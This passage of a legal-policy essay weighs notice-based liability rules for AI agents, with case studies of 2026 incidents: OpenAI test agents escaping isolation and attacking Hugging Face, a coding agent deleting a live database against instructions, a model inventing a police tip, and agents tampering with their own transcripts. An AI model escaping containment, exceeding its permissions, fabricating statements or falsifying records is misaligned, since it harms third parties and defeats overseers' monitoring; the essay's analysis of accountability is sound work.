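It protects a company that blocks suspicious activity in good faith from lawsuits over the interruption for up to 28 days while the company investigates, as long as its response is proportionate. Similar protection would suit agents well, because a developer could switch off an agent's purchasing function after a credible complaint without worrying that its business customers would sue.

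EU negotiators agreed on new payment rules in November 2025. If a scammer pretends to be a customer's bank and tricks the customer into paying, the bank will generally have to refund the money. An online platform that was told about the fraudulent content and did not remove it will have to repay the bank.

Suppose a fake advertisement costs ten customers €1,000 each before the bank reports it, and five more customers lose the same amount while the platform delays. The bank refunds all €15,000, including the losses from before the notice, and can recover €5,000 from the platform. The bank also has a financial reason to find scams and report them quickly, because it can't recover anything until someone has told the platform about the scam. That could make banks the kind of persistent complainants that Moore and Clayton found effective. But this rule gives the platform no reason to look for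 scams itself.

### What Meta did with its own estimates

A platform may know a great deal about scams without receiving a notice. In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta estimated that it would earn about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta also estimated that its users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day.

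According to Reuters, Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95% certain that the advertiser was committing fraud. It charged suspicious advertisers below that threshold higher prices to discourage them. If the software accurately rated 1,000 advertisers as 90% likely to be fraudulent, about 900 of them would be committing fraud, and Meta would keep taking money from all 1,000. Under a rule like the one in the YouTube case, Meta could argue that it did not know which of them were fraudulent.

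Notices did not always help either. According to a 2023 document, users submitted around 100,000 valid reports of scam messages each week, and Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them.

The documents also suggest why. Meta earned about $7 billion a year from the advertisements that looked most clearly fraudulent, and it expected regulatory fines of up to $1 billion. In early 2025 it told the team that vetted suspicious advertisers not to take action that would cost more than 0.15% of total revenue. At $7 billion a year, Meta would earn enough to cover Singapore's new maximum fine of S$10 million in about ten hours, although Singapore is a small part of Meta's market and could fine it more than once.

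Meta replied that the 10% estimate was rough and included many legitimate advertisements, and that the documents gave a selective view. It also said user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% over 18 months. Even so, the documents are strong evidence against a rule that depends on what a company chooses to treat as knowledge. A developer could set a similar threshold for its agents and take no action on any fault that its monitoring software rated as only 90% certain.

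### Refunds without notice or fault

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers whom scammers trick into sending money. The customer does not have to show that a bank was careless or had received a warning about the scammer. The customer's bank normally pays within five business days, and the bank that received the money covers half. The rule has some limits:

- The maximum refund is £85,000, and the bank can deduct up to £100.
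- The bank can refuse if the customer did not take enough care, unless the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the scam harder to resist.
- Payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a customer's own accounts do not count.

In the first 18 months, banks refunded £316 million, or 88% of the losses that the rule covers, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). That calculation includes some losses the banks did not have to refund, such as those above the maximum. For all scam payments, including those outside the rule, the share that victims got back rose from 54% to 65%. Which?'s *One year of the bank transfer fraud scheme* reports that banks dismissed a third of claims as out of scope between April and June 2025.

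The effect on the scams themselves is more relevant to AI agents. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that losses in the first year were £73 million (about 21%) lower than in 2023. Banks that received stolen money had rarely paid towards victims' losses before, and they now had a reason to look for criminals among their own customers. The largest falls were at the banks with the highest initial fraud rates.

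Because the rule applied to every bank at once, the evaluators had no unaffected group for comparison. The trade body UK Finance reported more scam claims in 2025. But it counts claims by the date banks close them, and victims of investment scams can take a long time to realise what has happened, so many of those claims probably concern older scams.

Some of the fraud may have moved to payments to foreign accounts, which the rule does not cover. Losses from those scams grew by £39 million a year. The banks also spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration. Frontier Economics estimates that, if the rule caused all of the growth in foreign scams, its overall effect was between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year. The evaluators still think the rule probably did more good than harm, because fraud would otherwise have kept growing.

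The regulator has seen no sign that automatic refunds make customers careless, which is a common objection to them. Banks rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care. A stronger criticism is that online platforms pay nothing towards the refunds, although about 69% of scam cases begin on them.

The British results support making companies pay for first harms, at least where the loss is money. Under a notice rule, receiving banks would have had much less reason to look for criminals' accounts before anyone reported them. For an agent that makes unauthorised purchases, a rule like the British one could have the card company refund the customer immediately and recover part of the cost from the developer.

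### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Nobody can make people forget an intimate image they have seen, whereas a bank can refund money, so the TAKE IT DOWN Act concentrates on removing such images quickly. IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* explains that the law's criminal ban on knowingly publishing real or AI-made intimate images without consent took effect on 19 May 2025. Platforms had another year to set up a removal process.

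The FTC (2026), the US consumer-protection regulator, now enforces the 48-hour deadline. It suggests that platforms number each request so that victims can track it, and it has opened a website for complaints about platforms that do not comply. Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect* notes that the agency has also sent warning letters. Victims cannot sue platforms under the Act, so its effect depends on how many cases the FTC brings. There seem to be no public figures yet on how quickly platforms remove images.

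The duty to remove duplicates covers only identical copies that the platform knows about. Software can find these by comparing digital fingerprints of the files. But if somebody crops the image or uses the same photograph to make a new fake, the result is a different image, and the victim may have to send another request.

Critics worry more about false requests. The Act has no equivalent of the DMCA's counter-notice, so a person has no statutory way to get a lawful image restored after a platform removes it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, warned before the law passed that people would use it to suppress lawful speech. The Act also protects platforms that remove lawful images in good faith and gives them only 48 hours to decide, so many platforms will probably grant any request that looks plausible.

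If the law copied the DMCA's procedure exactly, an abusive former partner could swear that the victim had consented, and the victim would then have to go to court to keep the image offline. A better compromise would let the person who posted the image appeal while it stays offline, and would penalize anyone who knowingly sends a false takedown request.

### Grok and the limits of removal

Removal can do little when software keeps making new images, as an episode in early 2026 showed. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by X's owner, xAI, to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or less. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

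At that rate, Grok would make about 545,000 more images in the 48 hours that the TAKE IT DOWN Act gives a platform to remove one. The Act's removal rules were not yet in force. They would not have covered many of these images anyway, because the Act's definition of an intimate image generally requires nudity or sexual conduct, and a picture of a woman in a bikini usually shows neither.

Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with xAI's founder, Elon Musk, sued the company in January. She alleged that she had told Grok she did not consent, and that it promised to stop but then produced more images of her. A notice rule for agents would have to specify whether telling the agent counts as telling the company. It probably should if the company invites complaints through the agent, since many victims will not know where else to send one. But because a chatbot's promise does not change the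 model, the company would then need a system that passes the complaint to someone who can act on it.

X could delete individual images, but it had to change Grok to prevent new ones. On 9 January X limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of users but did not change what the tools could do. Five days later it announced that Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothes. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation.

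The repair was incomplete. When Reuters reporters later tested the chatbot outside X's public posts, it produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests, including some where the reporter had said the person did not consent. A rule that requires a developer to change its system after a notice therefore needs a way to test the change. For example, it could require the developer to run the reported request and many variations of it through every version of the product it offers.

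### Banning the tool instead

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The EU added the ban in an amendment that took effect in July. Supplying a nudification app breaches the Act even if no victim has reported an image.

A ban is fairly easy to justify for an app that only generates intimate images, since it has almost no legitimate use. It is harder to justify for a general image editor, which also has ordinary uses such as removing a stranger from a holiday photograph. The version of the ban that the European Parliament backed in March 2026 exempted systems with effective safeguards against making intimate images. Under that version, a company such as xAI would have to show that its safeguards work. A court would ask for something similar in a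 negligence case, but only after someone had been harmed. The ban does not compensate anyone, so a person whose image circulates anyway still needs a removal process and a claim for damages.

Unlike nudification apps, most AI agents have substantial legitimate uses. An agent that can cancel a stranger's appointment can usually also book one for its user, and banning the agent would remove both functions. Bans therefore suit particular functions better than whole products. A regulator could, for instance, forbid agents from changing another person's booking without that person's consent, while still allowing the agents' other functions.

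## Who knew before the harm? AI agent incidents

Hugging Face could not have complained about OpenAI's agents before they broke into its servers in July 2026, because it did not know they existed. But about six weeks earlier, some of OpenAI's staff had seen an agent reach the internet from a research system that was supposed to be closed. Whether a notice rule would make OpenAI pay therefore depends on whether the company's own knowledge counts as notice. The same question arises in two other incidents from 2026, in which a coding agent deleted a company's database and a model under test sent the police a false tip about a murder.

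### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. To see their full abilities, it ran them without some of the safeguards in its products. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written on behalf of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI would score them.

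Between 11 and 13 July the agents took credentials, obtained a limited amount of internal data and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face had to investigate the intrusion and replace the credentials. OpenAI's technical report gives these dates for what its own staff knew:

- Late May: an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
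- 27 June: a security alert led staff to a test whose agents were using such a board. The staff on call advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test.
- 5 July: after an outage, staff found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, and over two days it closed the holes it had found.
- 7 July: OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests.
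- 8 July: agents reached the internet again by a different route. Three days later they were inside Hugging Face.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, after a separate alert.

OpenAI might have prevented the break-in by stopping the test in June or keeping the tests switched off for longer in July. It also had software that reads agents' written reasoning and flags misbehaviour, which it was already using on most of its internal coding agents but not on these tests. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate benefits from hindsight. An alert also helps only if someone acts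 on it, and the response failed at that step on 27 June.

The same post says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report published the same day says only that they "could have". A lawyer for Hugging Face would quote the post, because "should have" is close to admitting carelessness.

Most of what is known about the earlier warnings OpenAI received comes from OpenAI itself. The METR team read more than a thousand transcripts, but the agreed scope excluded the incidents during training and the company's own investigation, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. OpenAI's admissions are probably reliable, since it had little reason to invent them. It is harder to check its explanation that the leaders handling the July compromise did not understand the agents' messages.

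### PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a test copy of the company's system. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account. Crane writes that the agent hit a login problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

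The next morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy of the database and spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Within days Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, recovered the missing data, Tom's Hardware reported. The rental firms, small businesses that had never chosen to use the agent, still went through a weekend of disruption and a lot of work.

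According to Crane, Cursor had been warned in public. In December 2025 one of its staff acknowledged a "critical bug" after an agent deleted files when its user had told it not to run anything, and other users had described similar failures on Cursor's forum. Crane was angry and had already contacted lawyers, so a court would want to see the original posts.

Railway evidently knew that people delete things by mistake, because its website gave customers 48 hours to reverse the deletion of a volume. The interface that programs use had no such delay. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reports that the company extended the delay to programs within the week. Crane also complains that customers had spent years asking for tokens with narrower permissions. Railway replies that such tokens existed but that its set-up process did not make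 the choice obvious.

The 48-hour delay was probably the cheapest way to prevent the loss, but it was controlled by a company that had neither built nor deployed the agent. PocketOS could have kept a recent backup with another provider. Cursor could have made its software, rather than the model, require approval before any deletion. Cursor and PocketOS had both relied partly on written instructions. When asked why it had acted, the agent produced a "confession" listing the rules it had broken. A model's explanation after the event is poor evidence of what caused its behaviour, but this one supports Crane's claim that the rules were in place.

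### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, while OpenAI still did not know what its agents had done, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page, on a Philadelphia police site, asked the public for information about unsolved murders. Claude used the page's form to report seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene. Anthropic pointed out that the page contained no description, in a report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

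The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The harm was therefore slight, though a more convincing tip could have led detectives to investigate an innocent person.

Nobody noticed at first that Claude had sent a fake murder tip to Philadelphia police. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. The company disclosed it on 9 October, and the police criticised the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026) notes that Anthropic's report also covered other unintended actions by its models, including filing visa forms during tests.

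There is no public evidence that Anthropic knew beforehand that Claude might invent a witness statement. It did expect trouble of some kind, since its instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, the entry of personal data and any destructive submission, but they left Claude free to send ordinary forms. Running the test on saved copies of web pages, or using ordinary code to block submissions, would have prevented the tip. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

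After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked its cybersecurity tests and found the three intrusions into outside organisations. Anthropic says it had told Claude there was no internet connection, but that there was one because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner. If the review had covered every test with live internet access, Anthropic would probably at least have found the police tip weeks sooner.

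### What each rule would make the companies pay

The table applies the three rules to each incident. It splits the notice rule in two because the results depend heavily on whether a company's own knowledge counts as notice.

| Incident | Strict liability | Negligence | Notice rule, outside complaints only | Notice rule, own knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI pays | OpenAI probably pays, because it resumed testing without its best monitoring | OpenAI pays nothing | OpenAI pays if the earlier escapes were the same fault |
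| PocketOS | Cursor or Anthropic pays, perhaps less a share for PocketOS's own carelessness | Victims have an arguable case against Cursor and Railway, and PocketOS's lapses would reduce its claim | Cursor pays if earlier users had reported the same fault | Cursor also pays if its own tests had shown the fault |
| Police tip | Anthropic pays, but there is little to compensate | Anthropic was arguably careless, but there is little to compensate | Anthropic pays nothing | Anthropic pays nothing, unless it knew more than it has disclosed |

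The negligence column may overstate what victims could recover. The rental firms might recover nothing because they lost only money, and PocketOS's contracts with Cursor and Railway may limit what it can claim.

The last column for Hugging Face depends on how the rule defines a fault. OpenAI's technical report emphasises that the agents escaped in July through a separate, previously unknown flaw. If each software flaw is a separate fault, OpenAI owes nothing, because it acted on its warning of 5 July almost at once. But if the fault is that agents could get past the isolation, OpenAI restarted the tests without fixing it. The second definition makes more sense because the isolation was the safeguard that had failed, and agents that had already found two ways around it might well find a third.

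Cursor could make a similar argument, since the bug its employee acknowledged was in a particular planning mode that the PocketOS agent may not have been using. Cursor's customers would answer that both agents had destroyed data against explicit instructions, and that a company that has received several such reports should stop relying on instructions.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, in *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*. The claims in the complaint are so far allegations. Bonta calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. He also alleges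 that OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. He says the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

Neither of the suit's two legal theories requires a complaint from a victim. The first is that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a public nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes. It required proof that the companies actually knew the paint was hazardous, but not that they knew about the danger in any particular house. If courts treat AI agents the same way, OpenAI's general knowledge of how its models behave could matter much more than it would under the YouTube standard.

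The second theory is unfair competition. Bonta argues that OpenAI deceived the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its experiments. This claim depends on the difference between what the company said and what it did, so warnings that staff received in May and June would be useful evidence even if they were too vague to count as notice of a specific fault.

Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He is also asking for the return of money that people lost and for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalties would come to $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial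 for OpenAI. A court could instead count, for instance, each misleading statement or each person misled, but the orders to change practices and give up profits are likely to matter more.

OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also cited its technical report, the independent investigation, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for disclosing misbehaviour. The first argument could backfire, because it makes the danger look well known. It may also show that OpenAI was no worse than its competitors, but common practice did not excuse the tugboat owners who had no radios. OpenAI could not easily blame the agents' autonomy either, since AB 316 excludes autonomy as a standalone defence.

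The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI learned of the attack. Bonta says OpenAI claims to have discovered its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it, days later. OpenAI's technical report describes an internal alert on 19 July that led the company to contact Hugging Face. The difference hardly matters for a notice rule, since the break-in was over by 13 July on either account.

A private suit gives an example of stronger notice, although it concerns a chatbot rather than an agent. In Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a woman is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over a ChatGPT user who she says stalked her. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, she alleges that she sent OpenAI an abuse notice, and that the company called it "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict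 the account. Police later arrested the man, who faced charges including communicating bomb threats.

If Doe can prove this, OpenAI knew which user was dangerous, what he was doing and whom he threatened. A notice rule would cover the harm he did after that message. Hugging Face never had a chance to send such a message, so it would recover nothing under a rule that counts only outside complaints, even though OpenAI had weeks of internal warnings.

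### Should test results count as notice?

A company's own test results are often the only warning before an agent harms someone. But some results are too general to count as notice. OpenAI researchers described models cheating on their tasks a decade ago, and every developer now knows it happens. If that knowledge counted, companies would be on notice of almost any misbehaviour, and the rule would become strict liability.

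The sighting in late May was much more useful. OpenAI learned from it what the agents were doing and where, and could have paused or monitored the runs. A sensible rule would treat a test result as notice if it identifies a behaviour, the conditions in which it occurs and a safeguard that failed to stop it. A known rate of unauthorised purchases would count as notice under this rule, but not under the YouTube standard.

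In 2025 VentureBeat reported that, in tests, an earlier Claude model contacted the authorities when it thought its user was doing something seriously wrong. Under such a rule, this would have counted as notice to Anthropic if a later model had reported an innocent user to the police. It did not count as notice that Claude would pose as a murder witness to complete a form, because fixing the first behaviour would not have prevented the second.

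In the summer of 2026, Anthropic ran simulations designed to provoke serious misconduct in models from six companies, including its own and those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such results show that a model can misbehave, but they are weak evidence of how often it will do so in ordinary use. They should probably oblige a company to investigate its own product, and perhaps to restrict it if the possible harm is grave, but not make the company immediately liable for all similar harm.

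A rule also has to specify whose knowledge counts. On 27 June the staff on call knew that agents were using a message board, but the leaders who handled the next alert apparently did not understand what this meant. If only senior managers' knowledge counted, a company could avoid liability by keeping bad news from them. The law usually treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their jobs, and that approach would suit cases involving AI agents, at least for staff whose job is to respond to alerts.

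The main objection is that companies will test less if their results can be used against them. There is some evidence for this. Wijk and colleagues write that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting in outside researchers influenced their judgment while drafting. Bonta's complaint also draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, which other companies will have noticed.

Constructive knowledge would reduce the temptation to stop testing, just as it reduces the temptation to leave logs unread. The rule could also reward a quick response, for instance by barring victims from relying on a test result if the company paused the agent or fixed the fault before anyone was hurt. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A court could borrow that deadline, which suits agents much better than the 48 hours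 in the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

Logs are a limited source of knowledge, though. Wijk and colleagues spent roughly $400,000 worth of AI usage on their investigation, which centred on about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in those tests, so nobody could study them all that closely. Routine monitoring has to be cheaper and will miss more. Agents may also falsify the record. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated misreported some of the agent's actions because the agent had tampered with them, though only on a small scale.

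### Do the worst harms come with a warning?

Critics of notice rules say the rules fail when they are needed most, because the first harm from an agent could be a disaster. Supporters can reply that disasters rarely happen without smaller failures first, and that a company can learn from those failures.

The break-in at Hugging Face supports the reply fairly well. OpenAI's agents had reached the internet without permission by 26 May, 46 days before they entered Hugging Face's systems, and the company missed at least three chances to stop them. In May, agents also used exposed credentials to create a page on Hugging Face itself, though OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the later attack. The PocketOS deletion followed public reports of similar failures. Only the police tip had no known precursor of the same kind, and it was the least harmful of the three incidents.

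Three incidents cannot settle the question, and hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. Anyone who searches a large company's records after an accident will find something that resembles a warning. Bonta's figure gives a rough idea of how many similar signs led to nothing. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the attack on Hugging Face as "the most severe activity of this kind" that OpenAI has identified. If OpenAI has lost control of agents more than 80 times, then most of those losses of control did less damage. Some of the 80 may have come after July, so they may not all have been precursors. Even so, the pattern suggests that a company would have to act on many alarms to prevent one serious incident.

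METR wants outside investigators to be able to search training data for earlier incidents of the same type, according to The Decoder. Such searches would be a much better way to find out who knew before the harm than relying on examples a company chooses itself.

The precursors also have to reach someone who can act on them. Before the attack on Hugging Face, they were all inside OpenAI. A rule based on outside complaints can work badly, because a website that almost nobody uses is unlikely to have an owner who complains. In one episode, OpenAI's agents left roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers made the episode public in September, and that OpenAI acknowledged it had not disclosed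 the episode itself. After the attack on Hugging Face, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said it refused to answer (Fortune, 2026).

Companies and their partners can respond quickly once they are looking for trouble. On 28 July the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing OpenAI's models, detected unusual data transfers, stopped the tests and contained the activity within about an hour. OpenAI reports that a private testing firm, Irregular, notified it of another incident the next day. These alerts came a week after OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face incident, which had given everyone involved reason to take them seriously. In June, by contrast, OpenAI's staff had let a similar test continue.

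Future disasters may give less warning. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the METR investigators calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Some agents can already alter parts of their own transcripts, and they could become good enough at it to hide the small failures that a notice rule depends on. A company would then have no warning before the first serious harm, and of the rules compared here, only strict liability would reliably make it pay.

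## Who can act on a notice? Developers, deployers and open models

Suppose a travel company offers its customers an agent that watches prices. A customer asks it to report when a ferry gets cheaper, and the agent loads the ferry company's website ten times a second. The site crashes and nobody can book a crossing. The ferry company wants to complain but doesn't know that a travel company is involved. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, use a similar example to show that a victim can often see the harm but can't tell whose agent caused it.

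### Following one complaint

Four parties could do something about the crash. In this example the travel company rents computers from a cloud host to run the agent, and the developer runs the model on its own servers.

| Party | What it can see | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|
| User | The request, and any progress the agent reports | The task |
| Deployer (the travel company) | Customers' accounts, the agent's settings and the websites it visits | The task, the customer's account, the agent's permission to open the ferry site, or the whole deployment |
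| Cloud host | Who rents the computers and how much traffic they send | The whole deployment |
| Developer | What goes into and comes out of the model, and the deployer's account | The deployer's account, or a model version that many businesses use |

The ferry company's records contain the network address behind each visit, which leads to the cloud host. The host knows that the travel company is its customer, but it can't tell which task is causing the trouble. By itself, it can only cut off the agent for all of the travel company's customers. The travel company could find the task in its logs and stop it within minutes.

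The developer may see less than the ferry company expects. Chocron and colleagues point out that a company hosting a model sees only the calls to that model, not the agent's tools or how the agent uses them. A developer that also runs the agent, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Agent, sees much more.

Users can't always help either. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 widely used agents. It found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them, but none for four that run autonomously. Some business platforms could only stop all of a customer's agents at once.

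A notice duty would therefore work better if it required each recipient to pass the complaint along as well as use its own controls. The cloud host could meet the duty by forwarding the complaint to the travel company within an hour, and would have to cut off the agent only if the company did nothing.

Sometimes there is nobody to forward a notice to. After the coding agent published its attack on the software maintainer, The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reported that the agent was still active on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and that nobody had claimed responsibility. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, according to the victim's account in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Until then, GitHub was the obvious place to send a complaint, because it could close the agent's account.

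Notifying the right company may not be enough. Amazon sent its letter to Perplexity, the right recipient, but in September 2026 the appeals court left its ruling for Perplexity in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, concludes that no statute now lets retailers and publishers bar such agents. That may go too far, since contract and tort claims remain open, but a website owner's notice has little effect unless some law requires the recipient to act on it.

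### Tracing an agent through its model

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace an agent that is still active. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts a marker where the agent will read it. On the ferry site, the marker could be an invented booking reference. When the agent loads the page, it passes the reference to its model. The authorised body then gives the reference and the time to companies that host models, and each searches its logs for that short period. The company that finds a match knows which account is responsible and can warn the account holder, slow the agent down or suspend the account.

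In their tests this worked almost perfectly when the agent's operator was not trying to avoid detection. A hostile operator could remove the reference by having software rewrite each page before the model sees it. For those cases the researchers use features the agent needs for its task, such as a page's subject and layout, so removing them makes the agent worse at its job.

A notice rule could rely on this method only if companies keep logs and agree to search them. In the ferry case, the method would identify only the travel company's account with the developer, and the travel company would still have to work out which customer's task was responsible. It also can't trace an agent that visits only once, because somebody has to place the marker before the agent reads the page.

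### Identifiers and logs

Much of this investigation would be unnecessary if agents identified themselves. The simplest identifier is a label that the agent sends to each website it visits. Staufer and colleagues found that the developers of only seven of the 30 agents published stable labels and network addresses that a website could check. Six agents used labels that looked like an ordinary Chrome browser's and connected through home or local internet connections, so their visits resembled a person's. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm where they came from. These figures describe the end of 2025, and some companies may do more than they document.

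A label that names only the product doesn't help the travel company much if it runs 5,000 copies of its agent under one name, because the complaint could be about any of them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving each copy its own lasting identifier and logging its actions, its messages to other agents, its intermediate results and the relevant context. In the ferry case, the log would include the customer's request, the interval the agent chose between visits, and any error messages from the site. The paper notes that AIUC-1, an industry standard for agents, requires such logs. But in November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged it too early to tell whether identity and logging systems would work at scale.

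*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the law should connect every action by an AI to a human who can answer for it, much as banks must know who their customers are. In its example, a user lets an assistant speed up the home internet connection. Agents from several companies join in, and the house ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the agents have been gone for months, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection. The paper proposes a new kind of corporation, run by AI but owned by identifiable people, whose digital certificate would accompany each action. A notice rule could work with less, such as an address for complaints and a company that has to answer them.

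Identification also reduces privacy. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) reports that companies selling identity systems treat "no anonymous agents" as a basic requirement, and argues that accountability does not require this. It describes a national system in China designed to keep agents both anonymous and accountable. A notice rule could use something like a car's number plate. The ferry company would see a number and send its complaint to the keeper of the register, who would forward it without revealing the customer's name.

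Identifiers and logs help only if somebody uses them. Kolt argues for both, and for real-time monitoring, but warns against expecting too much. Having a person check every step would defeat the purpose of using an agent. Other AI systems could do the checking, but they can fail in the same ways, and people may rely on them too heavily. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision. Kolt adds that monitoring identifies problems but does not prevent them.

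A complaint can supply information that monitoring misses. The ferry company knows that real customers could no longer book, but the travel company's log might show only 36,000 successful page visits.

### Who should have to act?

The case for putting the developer first is that it can repair a fault for everyone. Gabison and Xian point out that users may be unable to recognise a defect, or to change how the agent works if they do. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so three companies could fix a great many agents. Developers object that they can't measure the risks they would be taking on, because they don't know how customers will use their models.

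One argument for putting the deployer first is that it chooses the agent's tools, permissions and customers. Gabison and Xian compare the deployer to an employer, which can be liable for hiring or supervising someone carelessly. Kolt discusses a weakness in this comparison. If liability depends on how much control a business exercises, the business can avoid liability by exercising none. The test would have to be how much control the business could reasonably have exercised.

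Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, would allocate liability by how independently the agent works. At levels 1 and 2, where the agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, liability would stay mostly with the user. At levels 3 and 4, it would begin to move to developers and the businesses that integrate their models. At level 5, where the agent decides and acts almost alone, they would bear most of it. The proposal follows British law on self-driving cars. Once a car is driving itself, its occupant is no longer responsible as the driver. An insurer compensates the victim quickly and can then recover the money from the company responsible, such as the manufacturer.

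An agent's level of autonomy is harder to determine than a car's. Using a similar five-level scale, Staufer and colleagues found that a single chat product could range from answering questions under the user's direction to acting on websites largely by itself. A court would have to decide which level applied when the harm occurred.

An agent's autonomy is also a poor indicator of who can respond to a complaint. The price-watching agent works almost alone, so Interface's scheme would put most of the responsibility on the developer's side, but only the travel company can stop the task without affecting anyone else. Autonomy may be a reasonable guide to who should pay for the first harm, but after a notice it makes more sense to hold each company responsible for the controls it has.

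Contracts can undo the law's allocation of liability. Interface argues that deployers often bear an unfair share of liability because they have little bargaining power with developers. Suppose the developer ignores repeated complaints about a fault it could repair for $10,000, and a court orders it to pay the ferry company $50,000. If the travel company has agreed to reimburse the developer for such claims, the developer saves $10,000 by not repairing the fault.

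Gabison and Xian think providers and users should divide the risks by contract, but only after legislators and courts have made clear who is liable to begin with. A notice rule could let companies share the cost of first harms however they like, but forbid a developer from passing on the cost of harm it failed to stop after a notice.

### The White House framework

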